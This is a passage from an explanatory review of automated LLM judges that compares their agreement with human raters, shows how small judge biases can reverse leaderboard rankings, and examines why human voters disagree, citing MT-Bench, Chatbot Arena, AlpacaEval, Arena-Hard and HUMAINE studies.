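| Raters | Draws included | Decisive votes only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and experts | 66% (1,343) | 85% (859) |
| Experts with each other | 63% (721) | 81% (479) |
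| GPT-4 and Arena users | 64% (3,066) | 87% (1,944) |

The second part gave similar results, except that the experts agreed with each other slightly more often than with GPT-4 when draws counted (67% versus 66%).

The two columns differ so much because raters usually disagree about which items are draws. The counts imply that when either GPT-4 or an expert called a draw, the other did too only about a third of the time. For two experts, the figure was a little over a quarter.

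Agreement on decisive votes also doesn't show how often a judge picks a winner. On the Arena votes, Claude and GPT-3.5 nearly matched GPT-4 on this measure, at 84% and 83%. With draws included, they fell to 53% and 54%, against GPT-4's 64%. Zheng and colleagues attribute the gap to GPT-4 picking a winner more often and having less position bias. A judge that picks a winner only in easy cases can score high on decisive votes but be of little use in other cases.

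The paper's abstract and conclusion give "over 80%" agreement, but only the results section states that this figure leaves out draws. Later papers have often repeated the figure without that condition. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), for example, cites over 80% agreement with human preferences on general chat and does not mention draws. The figure is correct, but it describes only the 64% of expert comparisons in which both sides named a winner. Some recent work reports agreement both with and without draws. In *MindTailor* (2026), which concerns emotional support, judges and people agreed on 69% of comparisons when draws were included and 77% when they were left out.

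The missing condition can also distort later analyses. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and found a gap of 34 to 41 points between raw agreement and kappa. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best by kappa, had 84.9% agreement but a kappa of only 0.511. Chance agreement, which they give as the reason for the gap, would explain only part of it, since 84.9% agreement with three equally likely verdicts would give a kappa of about 0.77. Their agreement rate leaves out the items that people called ties, while their kappa apparently includes them, which would account for most of the gap. Their results on RewardBench, whose pairs always have a preferred answer, support this reading. GPT-5.4 had 94.0% agreement there, which should give a kappa of 0.88 if the only difference is the correction for chance, and they report 0.879.

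Gemini's kappa of 0.511 works out to about 67% agreement with draws included, almost the same as GPT-4's 66% in 2023. Language models improved greatly in the three years between the two results but hardly got better at predicting these votes, which suggests that the votes themselves limit how high agreement can go.

### Human agreement as a yardstick

If two people agree on only 63% of items, a judge cannot be expected to agree with a randomly chosen person on 95%. Researchers therefore compare how often a judge agrees with people to how often two people agree with each other on the same items, which is called *human-human agreement*.

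Agreement between users is hard to measure. Each Arena battle has only one voter, so Zheng and colleagues could not calculate how often Arena voters agree with each other. Panel ratings of the same answers are only a partial substitute.

Measured agreement also depends on whether the judge is compared with one person or several. Zheng and colleagues give the example of three people who vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs of people agrees, so human-human agreement is 33%. A judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people, or 67%, so it scores higher than human-human agreement just by voting with the majority.

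Comparing the judge with the majority verdict raises the judge's score further. Suppose every item has an answer that most people prefer, and each rater, human or automated, picks it 80% of the time. Two such raters agree on 68% of items. A majority of three people picks the popular answer 90% of the time, so the judge agrees with that majority on 74%. The judge therefore looks better than the people, even though it picks the popular answer no more often than each of them does. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports that judges were closer to the human majority than pairs of people were to each other, and cautions that the comparison is not symmetric.

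The fairer approach is to compare people with the majority too. In the MT-Bench data, this reverses the ranking. GPT-4 matched the majority of experts on 85% of decisive votes, while individual experts matched it on 90%. With draws included, the rates were 67% for GPT-4 and 81% for experts. These figures somewhat overstate the experts' agreement, because each expert's own vote helped to form the majority and there were only about 1.6 votes per comparison. Leaving a person's vote out of the majority before comparing them with it removes this advantage. Formal tests for replacing a human rater build on this idea.

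A model judge can disagree with a person without being wrong. When an expert's vote differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the expert GPT-4's explanation. The experts called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Some of the original votes were probably careless, but people can also abandon a sound choice after reading a fluent explanation.

One person's rating habits can also lower the human agreement rate that models are compared with. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two researchers and two model judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, compared AI-written research proposals on five criteria. The judges gave the same verdict as a researcher 64% and 65% of the time, while the researchers matched each other 44% of the time. The researchers' rate was lower partly because one of them called ties in 30% to 83% of comparisons, depending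 on the criterion, while no other rater exceeded 17%. On clarity, the two researchers gave the same verdict in 20% of comparisons but never preferred opposite proposals. If only opposite preferences count as disagreement, the researchers agreed with each other 90% of the time, and the judges agreed with them 90% and 93% of the time. The study had 150 comparisons on ten topics, too few for those rates to show a clear difference.

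### Nine annotators who agreed and two judges that did not

Disagreement among human raters does not explain every case in which a model judges answers poorly. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, tested two judge models small enough to run on a local computer, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They scored answers from a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, tiny by current standards, which answered 100 questions three times each. Nine people scored all 300 answers from 0 to 100, and each judge model scored every answer three times using a written rubric.

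The annotators were almost interchangeable. The correlation between any two of them averaged 0.967 and never fell below 0.939. The judges came nowhere near their average score:

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the human mean | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Mean absolute error (points) | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| Signed bias (points) | +23.0 | +9.5 |
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |

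Both judges scored too generously, LLaMA especially, and both gave almost exactly the same scores when they rated the same answers again. This consistency doesn't show that the scores are accurate, because a judge can make the same error each time.

The two judges also agreed with each other more than with people, at a correlation of 0.531. If they shared only what each had in common with the human scores, we would expect a correlation of about 0.09 (0.275 × 0.340). Both evidently reward some qualities that the annotators did not, so a developer who took the second judge's agreement as confirmation of the first would be misled.

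Results by subject show why a single measure is not enough. Qwen had its smallest mean error on instruction following, 16.4 points, but its correlation with human scores there was only 0.154. On factual questions its scores were further from the human ones, with a mean error of 19.5 points, but it was much better at telling good answers from bad ones, with a correlation of 0.678. LLaMA's correlation ranged from 0.592 on factual questions to 0.026 on mathematics.

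Annotators rarely agree this closely, and the answers probably explain part of the agreement. Half of the answers were 77 characters or shorter, and a model as weak as this GPT-2 makes many plain errors that anyone would mark down. Tiwari does not describe how the annotators were recruited or trained, so shared instructions or similar backgrounds may also have contributed. People comparing two competent answers from current chatbots must weigh subtler differences, such as tone or level of detail.

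*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) found much lower agreement. People ranked four answers to the same prompt, and two people put a given pair of answers in the same order only 48.4% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. A DeepSeek model matched people on 53.7% of pairs. The human figure is based on just 20 items, but when people agree with each other this rarely, a model's disagreement with a person is almost no evidence of how well the model judges answers.

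Tiwari's result therefore shows that human inconsistency is not why these two judges failed. It does not show how a frontier judge would do on good answers, and 0.967 is not a level of agreement to expect among chatbot users.

### How much agreement varies by task

In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested whether one model could replace people across many kinds of rating. Their collection, JUDGE-BENCH, contains more than 70,000 items from 20 datasets that people had already rated, including translations, summaries, dialogue and chains of reasoning. They gave eleven models the human raters' original instructions where these existed.

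GPT-4o had the best averages, with a kappa of 0.28 on judgments with fixed categories and a Spearman correlation of 0.50 on graded scores. But its agreement varied widely, with a kappa of 0.84 on one set of instruction-following judgments and −0.24, worse than chance, on one set of safety ratings. When a model refused to answer or replied in the wrong format, the researchers substituted a random rating, which pulls agreement towards zero but cannot explain a clearly negative result. All the models agreed with human raters more closely on human-written text than on machine-written text, which is a problem for using them to rate chatbots.

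Where several people had rated each item, Bavaresco and colleagues estimated an upper bound on the model's agreement with people from the agreement between one rater and the combined ratings. GPT-4o nearly reached this bound on one dataset of summaries, with a kappa of 0.72 against 0.74. On one set of dialogue judgments it scored 0.05 against 0.58, so the task's difficulty for people can't fully explain the model's low agreement. On generated recipes, its correlation of 0.78 exceeded the estimated bound of 0.65. This can happen because the bound measures how closely a single person's ratings match the group's, and a model's ratings may match them more closely.

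GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer judges can agree closely with people on narrow questions. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether AI agents recognise when not to act, GPT-5.4 matched the human majority on 97.1% of 277 responses.

Models and people still disagree on harder social judgments. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 decide whether chatbot replies broke rules against behaviour such as flattery or encouraging dependence. On 90 replies, it agreed with six annotators 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), close to the 88.9% (0.76) among the annotators. Its agreement with individual annotators ranged from 76.7% to 93.3%, so the choice of annotator made more difference than the 2.2-point gap between the two overall rates. Huang and colleagues call a kappa of 0.71 substantial, while *AdversaBench* would call it moderate.

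In a second study, with 180 new replies spread evenly over nine rules, the judge agreed with people 82.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% agreement among people. On flattery, the judge agreed with people only 70% of the time, while people agreed with each other 90% of the time. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each agreed with people 65% of the time. The flattery figures come from only 20 replies, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but all three judges fell short on this rule, which the overall rate of 82.2% doesn't show.

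## Why rankings can agree when single verdicts do not

A judge that often disagrees with individual users can still rank chatbots in the same order as users do overall. A ranking depends on each chatbot's average result over many comparisons, so the judge's mistakes on single answers have little effect if they cancel out, but they can reverse the order if they favour one chatbot.

### How errors cancel and how a small lean stops them

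Suppose users prefer model A to model B in 60% of battles. An automated judge matches each vote 65% of the time and is equally likely to be wrong whichever model the user chose. In 100 battles, it picks A in 39 of the 60 that users gave to A, and in 14 of the 40 that they gave to B, so A wins 53 times. The judge ranks the two models in the same order as users do, but A's margin over an even split shrinks from ten points to three.

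If *p* is the share of users who prefer A and *a* is the judge's agreement rate, then

$$\text{judge's share for A} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (2a - 1)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

When *a* is 65%, every margin shrinks to 30% of its size. The number of comparisons needed to tell a margin from luck grows with the inverse square of the margin, so ranking with the judge takes (10/3)², or about eleven, times as many comparisons as ranking with users. Automated verdicts are often cheap enough to collect that many.

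If the judge also has a constant lean of four points toward B, perhaps because B writes longer answers, A's share falls from 53% to 49% and B comes out ahead. More data cannot correct this and only makes the wrong order look more certain. The agreement rate hardly changes, falling from 65% to about 63% if the four extra verdicts for B per 100 battles come at random from those the judge would have given to A. Even a judge that matched 80% of votes would get the order wrong if all its errors favoured B, because A would then win only 40 battles in 100.

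The same four-point lean would not reverse the order of two models if users preferred one over the other by more than about 63 to 37, a lead of about 95 Elo points. A judge can therefore rank very unequal models correctly and still put close rivals in the wrong order.

### Judges that are less noisy than users

In the example, every mismatch is the judge's error, but users' votes are noisy too. Suppose A gives the answer most people would prefer on five prompts out of six, and each user picks the more popular answer only 65% of the time. Users again prefer A in 60% of battles. A judge that always picks the more popular answer would match 65% of votes, as before, but it would prefer A in 83% of battles. This judge would need about one eleventh as many comparisons as users. A judge that matches 65% of votes could therefore be much noisier than users or much steadier.

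Han and Kim found large differences of this kind among their five judges. They ranked the nine models in their Arena battles by users' votes and by each judge's verdicts, then compared each judge's ranking with the users' ranking using *Kendall's tau*. This is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order.

| Judge | Kappa with single votes | Model pairs in users' order (of 36) | Kendall's tau |
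|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 34 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 34 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 30 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 30 | 0.67 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 21 | 0.17 |

Han and Kim found a median tau of 0.67. Before running the judges, they had registered the common expectation that agreement on votes would be low but the median tau would exceed 0.8.

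In 23 of the model pairs, users favored one model by at least 60 to 40. On 22 of these, Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably gave the users' order with 25 verdicts per pair, while user votes took 50 or more to do the same on eight pairs. These two judges were evidently steadier than individual users. With up to 100 verdicts per pair, Opus did not reliably give the users' order on eight of the 23 pairs, and Luna did not on 16.

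Nine models are too few to tell a lean from random error using tau, but Han and Kim also measured leans directly. They counted a win as 100 points and a draw as 50. On that scale, Luna scored Anthropic's models 24.5 points higher than users did, six times the lean in the example above. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, so the result may not hold in normal use.

A judge's accuracy on single answers is also a poor guide to how well it will rank models. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) assessed the same judges against one set of human judgments, both by how often they picked the preferred answer and by how well they ordered the models. The two methods ranked the judges in substantially different orders.

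In some fields, averaging verdicts helps little, whichever judge is used. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which covers marketing ideas, reports that Spearman correlations between automated judges and human panels were typically 0.35 or less, and that changing the judge often reordered the models.

### AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard

In 2024, developers used automated benchmarks to predict a model's Arena rank before release, and the benchmarks' makers validated them by their correlation with Arena.

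AlpacaEval used a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo to compare each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. The judge tended strongly to pick longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) prompted the baseline model to be concise or detailed, and its win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%.

To remove the lean, they fitted a formula that predicts the judge's choice between model *m* and baseline *b* on instruction *x*:

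$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \operatorname{logistic}\left[(\theta_m - \theta_b) + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{\Delta L}{\sigma}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right]$$

The first term is the difference in strength between the models. The second is based on the tanh of Δ*L*/σ, where Δ*L* is the difference in length between the two answers and σ is its standard deviation. Because tanh flattens out, each further increase in the length difference has less effect. The third term accounts for the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero and averaging over all instructions gives an estimate of what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long.

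After this correction, the baseline model's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6%. One version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places. The Spearman correlation with Arena across 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although chance could explain a gain of that size (p = 0.07).

Arena-Hard used harder prompts. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) started with 200,000 prompts from Arena users. A language model scored them on seven qualities, such as specificity and the need for problem-solving, and the researchers kept 500. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each model's answers with a baseline model's, judging each pair in both orders, for about $20 per model.

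Across 20 leading models, Arena-Hard's ranking had a correlation of 0.932 with Arena's. The correlation was 0.949 with Arena's votes on hard English prompts, adjusted for length and formatting, and rose to 0.986 when Arena-Hard's scores were adjusted the same way. The correlation also depended heavily on which model judged the answers. With the same prompts, the correlation with Arena's general ranking was 0.952 when Gemini 1.5 Pro was the judge and 0.705 when Llama-3-70B was.

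### Why a high correlation says little about close models

Suppose a leaderboard has 20 models in ten close pairs, and a judge reverses every close pair but gets all other comparisons right. Each model is one place from its correct rank, so the judge's ranking still has a Spearman correlation of 0.985 with the correct one. But the judge would be wrong every time a developer had to choose between the two models in a close pair.

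Two rankings can easily reach a high correlation when the models differ widely in strength. Length-controlled AlpacaEval correlated with Arena at 0.98 over 38 models, but at 0.919 over the 20 leading models that Li and colleagues used. Their reference ranking was also slightly later and covered only English, so the narrower range of strength may not explain the whole drop.

Gao and colleagues tested the effect of similar model ratings more directly. They kept only pairs of models whose order Arena's votes had settled, then removed the pairs with the widest rating gaps step by step. When GPT-4o judged answers to AlpacaEval's prompts, its agreement with Arena's order fell by 25 points once the remaining pairs were about 40 rating points apart. Users would prefer the stronger model in such a pair about 56% of the time.

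*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons on which judges are least consistent often matter least for recovering a ranking, because the models being compared are so close in quality. This is a fair defence of using a judge to rank many models. It is less helpful to someone choosing between two versions of one model, since every comparison they care about is close.

A correlation also ignores uncertainty. LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran Arena, therefore introduced a stricter measure with Arena-Hard. A pair of models scores 1 if both rankings separate the two models with confidence and in the same order, −1 if they do so in opposite orders, and 0 if either ranking cannot separate them with confidence. In the results from Li and colleagues, MT-Bench had a Spearman correlation of 0.899 but scored only 26.6% on this measure, because its confidence intervals were too wide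 to separate most models. Arena-Hard scored 90.9% and length-controlled AlpacaEval 82.5%. *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* (2024) gives lower scores for these two benchmarks, 75.5% and 64.4%, apparently for ten models.

### How many votes close models need

Users' own votes may not settle the order of two close models either. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a simple formula for the number of decisive votes required:

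$$n \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

Here δ is the margin over an even split, so a 55% preference has a δ of 0.05. With *n* votes, a real difference of size δ has a 90% chance of being statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The table applies the formula to users and to the first example's judge, which matches 65% of votes.

| Users who prefer A | A's lead (Elo points) | User votes needed | Judge verdicts needed | Lean that cancels A's lead with the judge |
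|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70 | 263 | 2,900 | 3 points |
| 55% | 35 | 1,050 | 11,700 | 1.5 points |
| 52% | 14 | 6,600 | 73,000 | 0.6 points |
| 51% | 7 | 26,300 | 292,000 | 0.3 points |

The bottom row corresponds to the gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon on Arena's text board. Arena can also use their battles with other models, but a judge with a lean of a third of a point could rank the two in the wrong order. No study of judges cited here measures leans that finely.

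Lee found 34 pairs of models on Chatbot Arena with at least 200 decisive votes each. In six of them (17.6%), users' preference was within ten points of even. The median distance from even among those six was 7.2 points, which takes about 506 decisive votes to detect. Draws increase the number of battles needed, especially for close models, which draw more often. The median draw rate was 21.1% for the close pairs and 11.4% for all 34, so getting 506 decisive votes for a close pair would take about 640 battles.

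In the Arena sample, the median pair had a margin of 32 points, equal to a lead of about 265 Elo points, and needed only 26 votes. These figures do not support the claim in Lee's abstract that most comparisons have small margins. The sample therefore consists largely of mismatches and probably understates how often people now compare nearly equal models. On BigCodeArena, where users can run the code before they vote, 27 of 66 pairs were within ten points of even, although some of those pairs had as few as ten votes.

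A test with too few votes may find no significant difference between models that do differ. With 263 votes, a test would usually miss a real 55% preference.

### Rank intervals on Arena

A leaderboard sorted by score always has a first place, even if the models are equally good. Levtsov and Ustalov simulated three programs that answered at random, and a Bradley-Terry ranking still placed one of them above the others.

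Arena therefore publishes a *rank spread* beside each model's rank, calculated from the confidence intervals around the models' scores. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own.

These spreads can be very wide on boards for a single subject. On Arena's mathematics board in October 2026, the top model's rank could be anywhere from 1 to 29, and the top five models averaged 27 possible ranks each. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and proposes narrowing the spreads by adding a judge's predictions to users' votes.

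The top model is still less likely to be 29th than first. It would fall that far only if its true score were at the bottom of its interval and the true scores of 28 others were high enough in theirs. It is still the best single guess for the best model, but the votes do not rule out that any one of those 28 is better.

Arena counts two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, which can hide a difference that the votes have established. Suppose model X has a score interval of 1,500 to 1,510, model Y has 1,480 to 1,490, and a new model Z, with few votes, has 1,460 to 1,530. X could rank first or second and Y second or third, so they count as tied, although X's whole interval is above Y's. For choosing between two models, the difference between their scores, with its own margin of error, is a better guide.

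### When two leaderboards disagree

Suppose a chatbot ranks fourth on a leaderboard based on users' votes, with a plausible range of 1 to 15, and twelfth on an automated judge's leaderboard, with a plausible range of 5 to 20. Any rank from 5 to 15 fits both leaderboards, so the eight-place gap is no evidence that the judge and users value different things. Ranking fourth on both would be equally weak evidence that they value the same things.

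If both boards separate two models with high confidence but rank them in opposite orders, that is much better evidence that users and the judge have different preferences. Even then, the boards may differ because they use different prompts or count draws differently. Narrow intervals on the judge's board do not establish how users would rank the models, because the intervals account for chance in the sample of battles but not for bias in the judge.

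Han and Kim used the same battles for both rankings, which removed the difference in prompts. Users' votes confidently separated 23 pairs of models. Haiku and Flash-Lite also separated all 23, but each put one pair in the opposite order from users. Opus separated 17 and reversed two of them, while Luna separated 14 and reversed seven. Those seven reversals are good evidence that Luna, as tested, preferred different answers than users did. The nine pairs Luna could not separate are not good evidence of this, because more verdicts might have put them in either order.

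## Disagreement that comes from differences between people

People can vote differently on the same two answers for several reasons. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to tell a flatmate that the rent is late. One answer is a two-line message ready to send, and the other is a page of advice on difficult conversations. Two panel raters compare them. Ana votes for the message and Ben for the advice. Ben's vote has four possible explanations:

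- Carelessness: he clicked a button without reading the answers.
- Inconsistency: he read both, but would choose the message if someone asked him again next week.
- A stable difference: he likes full explanations and votes for them on most topics.
- More than one right answer: the prompt doesn't show whether the user wants words to send or help in thinking the problem through, so both votes are defensible.

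Ben's vote looks the same in the data in all four cases. Separating them takes other information:

| Data | What researchers can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Test pairs with an obvious answer | Whether a rater is reading |
| Repeat votes by one person on the same pair | How often people change their minds |
| One person's votes on many prompts | Lasting tastes and habits |
| Several raters on the same pair | Which pairs divide people |

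These methods work best together. For example, votes from several raters can show that people disagree about which of two answers is better, but only repeat votes from the same raters can show whether those on each side would choose the same answer again.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) combines three of these checks. Eight people rated how similar two answers were, and the researchers hid some identical pairs among the rest. The raters gave these the top score in 46 of 48 judgments. When they later saw other pairs again in reverse order, no rating changed by more than one point on a five-point scale. Carelessness and inconsistency therefore explain little of the disagreement among these raters. However, similarity is probably easier to judge consistently than preference.

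### Careless votes

Nobody knows what share of Arena's voters click at random. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, replaced some of 55,000 public votes on 64 models with random votes and recalculated the ranking to estimate how much random voters could distort it. With 10% random votes, two of the three models they followed moved by five places, one up and one down. With 1%, the largest move was two places.

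Random votes, like a judge's random errors, narrow the gaps between models without favouring any of them. Replacing a tenth of all votes with random ones turns a 60% preference into 59%. The five-place moves probably happened in large part because the dataset was small, with only about 1,700 votes per model. On a board with millions of votes, the same share of random votes should change fewer ranks. Votes meant to promote one model distort the ranking more. When they made up 10% of the total, the promoted model, one of three, rose by four to nine places.

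Careless votes are also hard to remove, because a filter that drops people who often disagree with everyone else would drop sincere voters too. Zhao and colleagues gave four computer science students clear instructions and unlimited time to compare answers to open questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students' chance-corrected agreement still ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, depending on the models and the quality they were judging, so such a filter could easily have dropped them as careless. The researchers suggest comparing each person's overall ranking of the models, since people who differ on single answers tend to agree more about models.

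### The same person asked twice

Few researchers have asked chatbot users to judge the same answers twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one answer in each pair used stored facts about the person. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices.

When raters voted a second time, they preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 74% for answers they had first called "much better" and 59% for "slightly better". With so few comparisons, the overall rate has a margin of error of at least ten points, and chance could explain the difference between strong and slight preferences. A repeat vote of "about the same" also seems to count as a change, so raters probably reversed their preference in fewer than 32% of comparisons.

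The format of the task also matters. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 students judge 720 pairs of chatbot answers, with two students per pair. The students scored each answer from one to five and, at a separate time, chose the better of the two. A student's scores and direct choice gave the same verdict (A, B or no preference) 60% of the time, while two different students' direct choices matched 59% of the time. Changing the format therefore altered verdicts about as often as changing the person did.

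Only about a quarter of the items on which two students strongly disagreed in one format also produced strong disagreement in the other, although the students and the answers were the same. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few items are ambiguous in every format. But they measured disagreement differently in each format. Two people can give an answer very different scores and still agree that it is better than the alternative, so some of the mismatch between formats is not evidence about ambiguity.

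Automated judges are inconsistent too. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent judge on MT-Bench, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

### HUMAINE's 66% ceiling

Prolific trained a program on HUMAINE participants' votes to predict which answer they would choose. The program used the length, structure, hedging and flattery of each conversation, along with quality scores from a language model. It was right about 66% of the time, compared with 59% for a version that used only numerical summaries of the text's meaning. The full program was just as accurate for people whose votes were not in its training data.

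The researchers then tried several ways to do better:

- A language model read both conversations and predicted the winner itself, in one version with the voter's explanations of earlier choices. Accuracy changed by about one point.
- A statistical model sorted voters into groups with different tastes. This brought no improvement.
- A language model looked at votes and proposed features that might explain them, such as naming sources or committing to a recommendation. When the researchers scored these features without showing who had won, accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

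In the last result, the model's reasons for votes it had already been shown were convincing, but they didn't help to predict new votes. This is a reason to be cautious about explanations in general.

Prolific leaves open whether the other 34% is noise. It says that the missing information could be real but undetected, or that people might vote differently on another day, and that only a test-retest study could distinguish between these explanations. As of June 2026, Prolific had not run one.

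Some arithmetic shows what such a study could settle. Suppose each vote matches the person's usual preference with probability *q*. Two votes on the same pair then match with probability

$$s = q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

If people repeat 68% of their votes, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, *q* is 80%, so a program that knew everyone's usual preference would be right 80% of the time. HUMAINE's predictor would be 14 percentage points below that.

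But people may be certain about some pairs and undecided about others. If they always repeat their choice on 36% of pairs and choose at random on the rest, they also repeat 68% of their votes. No program could then be right more than 68% of the time, so 66% would be close to the best possible score. Prolific's predictor did worst when the two answers were close, which fits this second case but could also mean that it missed subtle differences.

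A high repeat rate, such as 90%, would show that the predictor misses at least 24 points of real preference. A rate near 68% would leave the question open. A third vote on each pair would not help, because both cases above give three matching votes 52% of the time. Distinguishing the two cases using only repeated votes takes four votes per pair.

Prolific offers one further argument for a natural ceiling, but the evidence for it is very weak. A single factor accounts for 65% of the variation in the five ratings on HUMAINE's ballot, and Prolific thinks the match with the 66% accuracy is probably not a coincidence. The 65% measures how closely a person's five answers go together, not how well votes can be predicted. If each person answered all five questions the same way, it would be 100%, and their votes might still be impossible to predict from the conversation. The scales differ too, since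 guessing gives an accuracy of 50%, while the largest factor in five unrelated ratings would account for about 20% of the variation.

Preferences may be predictable even when attempts to predict them fail. On the strong preferences in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language model given the user's stored facts chose the preferred answer 59.6% of the time. A simple formula, trained on other participants' votes and using about a dozen features of the answers, chose it 72.8% of the time. The 13-point gap came from information in the answers that the language model had failed to use.

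### What a rater's background and history predict

Prolific's headline finding is that demographics explain about 1% of how people judge, but that figure is for how well age, country, education and ethnicity together predict how much people write in the optional comments. Prolific also measured the link between demographics and how people weigh the four narrower questions against the overall winner. That link had a Cramér's V of about 0.05, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1. Neither number measures how well demographics predict the winner.

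Petrova and colleagues, using earlier HUMAINE data, found that age was the main demographic divide and that a model's rank could differ substantially between age groups. The two findings are compatible. Suppose 52% of Americans and 48% of Britons prefer model A to model B. A program given a voter's country could guess their preference correctly only 52% of the time, yet A would lead in the United States and trail in Britain. Prolific reports similar splits, with DeepSeek's models and Qwen's flagship ranking on average three or four places higher in the United States than in Britain.

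A person's voting history is more useful for predicting draws. Prolific measured this with the *AUC*, which here is the chance that a program gives a higher probability of a draw to a randomly chosen draw than to a randomly chosen decisive vote. Guessing gives 0.5. Adding the rater's history raised the AUC from 0.56 to between 0.65 and 0.70. Some people call draws more readily than others, so any draw rate depends partly on who voted.

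Raters also have lasting habits in how they reach an overall choice. Prolific grouped votes by how well the four narrower ratings agreed with that choice. In about 42% of decisive votes, nearly all the ratings favoured the winner. In 41%, some favoured the winner and the rest were ties, and in 17%, at least one favoured the loser. Raters who had produced one of these patterns once were on average 2.7 times as likely to produce it again as chance would predict. Because the patterns are partly defined by ties, the habit of calling draws may explain some of this repetition.

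Prolific concludes from these results that people largely agree on which answer is better once they pick a winner, and differ mainly in whether they pick one. The data cannot establish that agreement, because no two HUMAINE participants vote on the same conversation. Raters' past votes did not predict winners, but this is also weak evidence of shared taste, because most raters cast few votes. The study has about two decisive votes per person, which is hardly enough to reveal a preference for brief answers, and only 2,386 people made five or more comparisons.

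### Prompts with two defensible verdicts

Suppose a user shows a chatbot a poem and asks if it is any good, and the chatbot replies, "Not yet. The rhymes are forced and the last verse repeats the first." A careful rater could judge the reply rude because it is blunt about something personal, or not rude because the user asked for an opinion and got specific criticism.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, use the term *rating indeterminacy* for cases where more than one rating can be correct. Researchers usually test a model judge against the majority human rating, which they treat as correct. This can lead them to choose the wrong judge when people and models handle indeterminate cases differently.

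Suppose 100 people consider the reply about the poem. Thirty think only "not rude" is reasonable, 10 think only "rude" is, and 60 would accept either. If they have to choose, all 60 give the chatbot the benefit of the doubt and pick "not rude", so that label wins 90 to 10 and is treated as correct. If two judges both rate either label as reasonable, but one defaults to "not rude" and the other to "rude", only the first is scored as correct.

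Now suppose the developer wants to catch every reply that at least half of users could reasonably call rude. Seventy of the 100 people accept that verdict, so the second judge is correct to flag the reply, but the developer would have rejected that judge based on the 90-to-10 count.

In an earlier draft, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), Guerdan and colleagues describe how people's views turn into the counts that researchers see:

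$$O = F\,E\,\theta$$

Here θ is the share of people who, if they judged carefully, would accept only "rude", only "not rude", or both. *E* describes lapses that make people report a different set of verdicts. *F* describes how people choose one verdict when they accept both, and *O* is the final count. The researchers prove that when the form has no "either" option, *O* is not enough to work out θ, even without lapses. In the example, 90 people who accept only "not rude" and 10 who accept only "rude" would produce the same count.

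The remedy is to let raters tick every verdict they find reasonable, or to add an option for cases that could go either way. In simulations, one rating per item on such a form was as useful for choosing an automated judge as three ratings that each forced a single verdict. Careless errors affected the choice of judge less than forced verdicts did, even when people made errors 30% of the time, because the errors affected only the human ratings and barely changed the order of the judges. But they distorted estimates of how common a fault was. The simulations also assume that all raters are equally prone to error, which isn't true of real crowds.

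In the final study, with 11 rating tasks and nine judge models, the judge chosen by the usual method performed up to 31% worse than the one chosen by the researchers' method.

### Models and people divided by the same texts

If ambiguity causes much of the disagreement between models and people, they should disagree mostly on items that also divide people. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) tested this on text coding, in which a reader decides whether a passage fits a category. The study took one yes-or-no question from each of 14 political science studies, such as whether a text contains negative campaigning, and drew 100 texts per study. The three researchers, all doctoral students, coded every text without discussing it, and 13 language models followed the same written rules.

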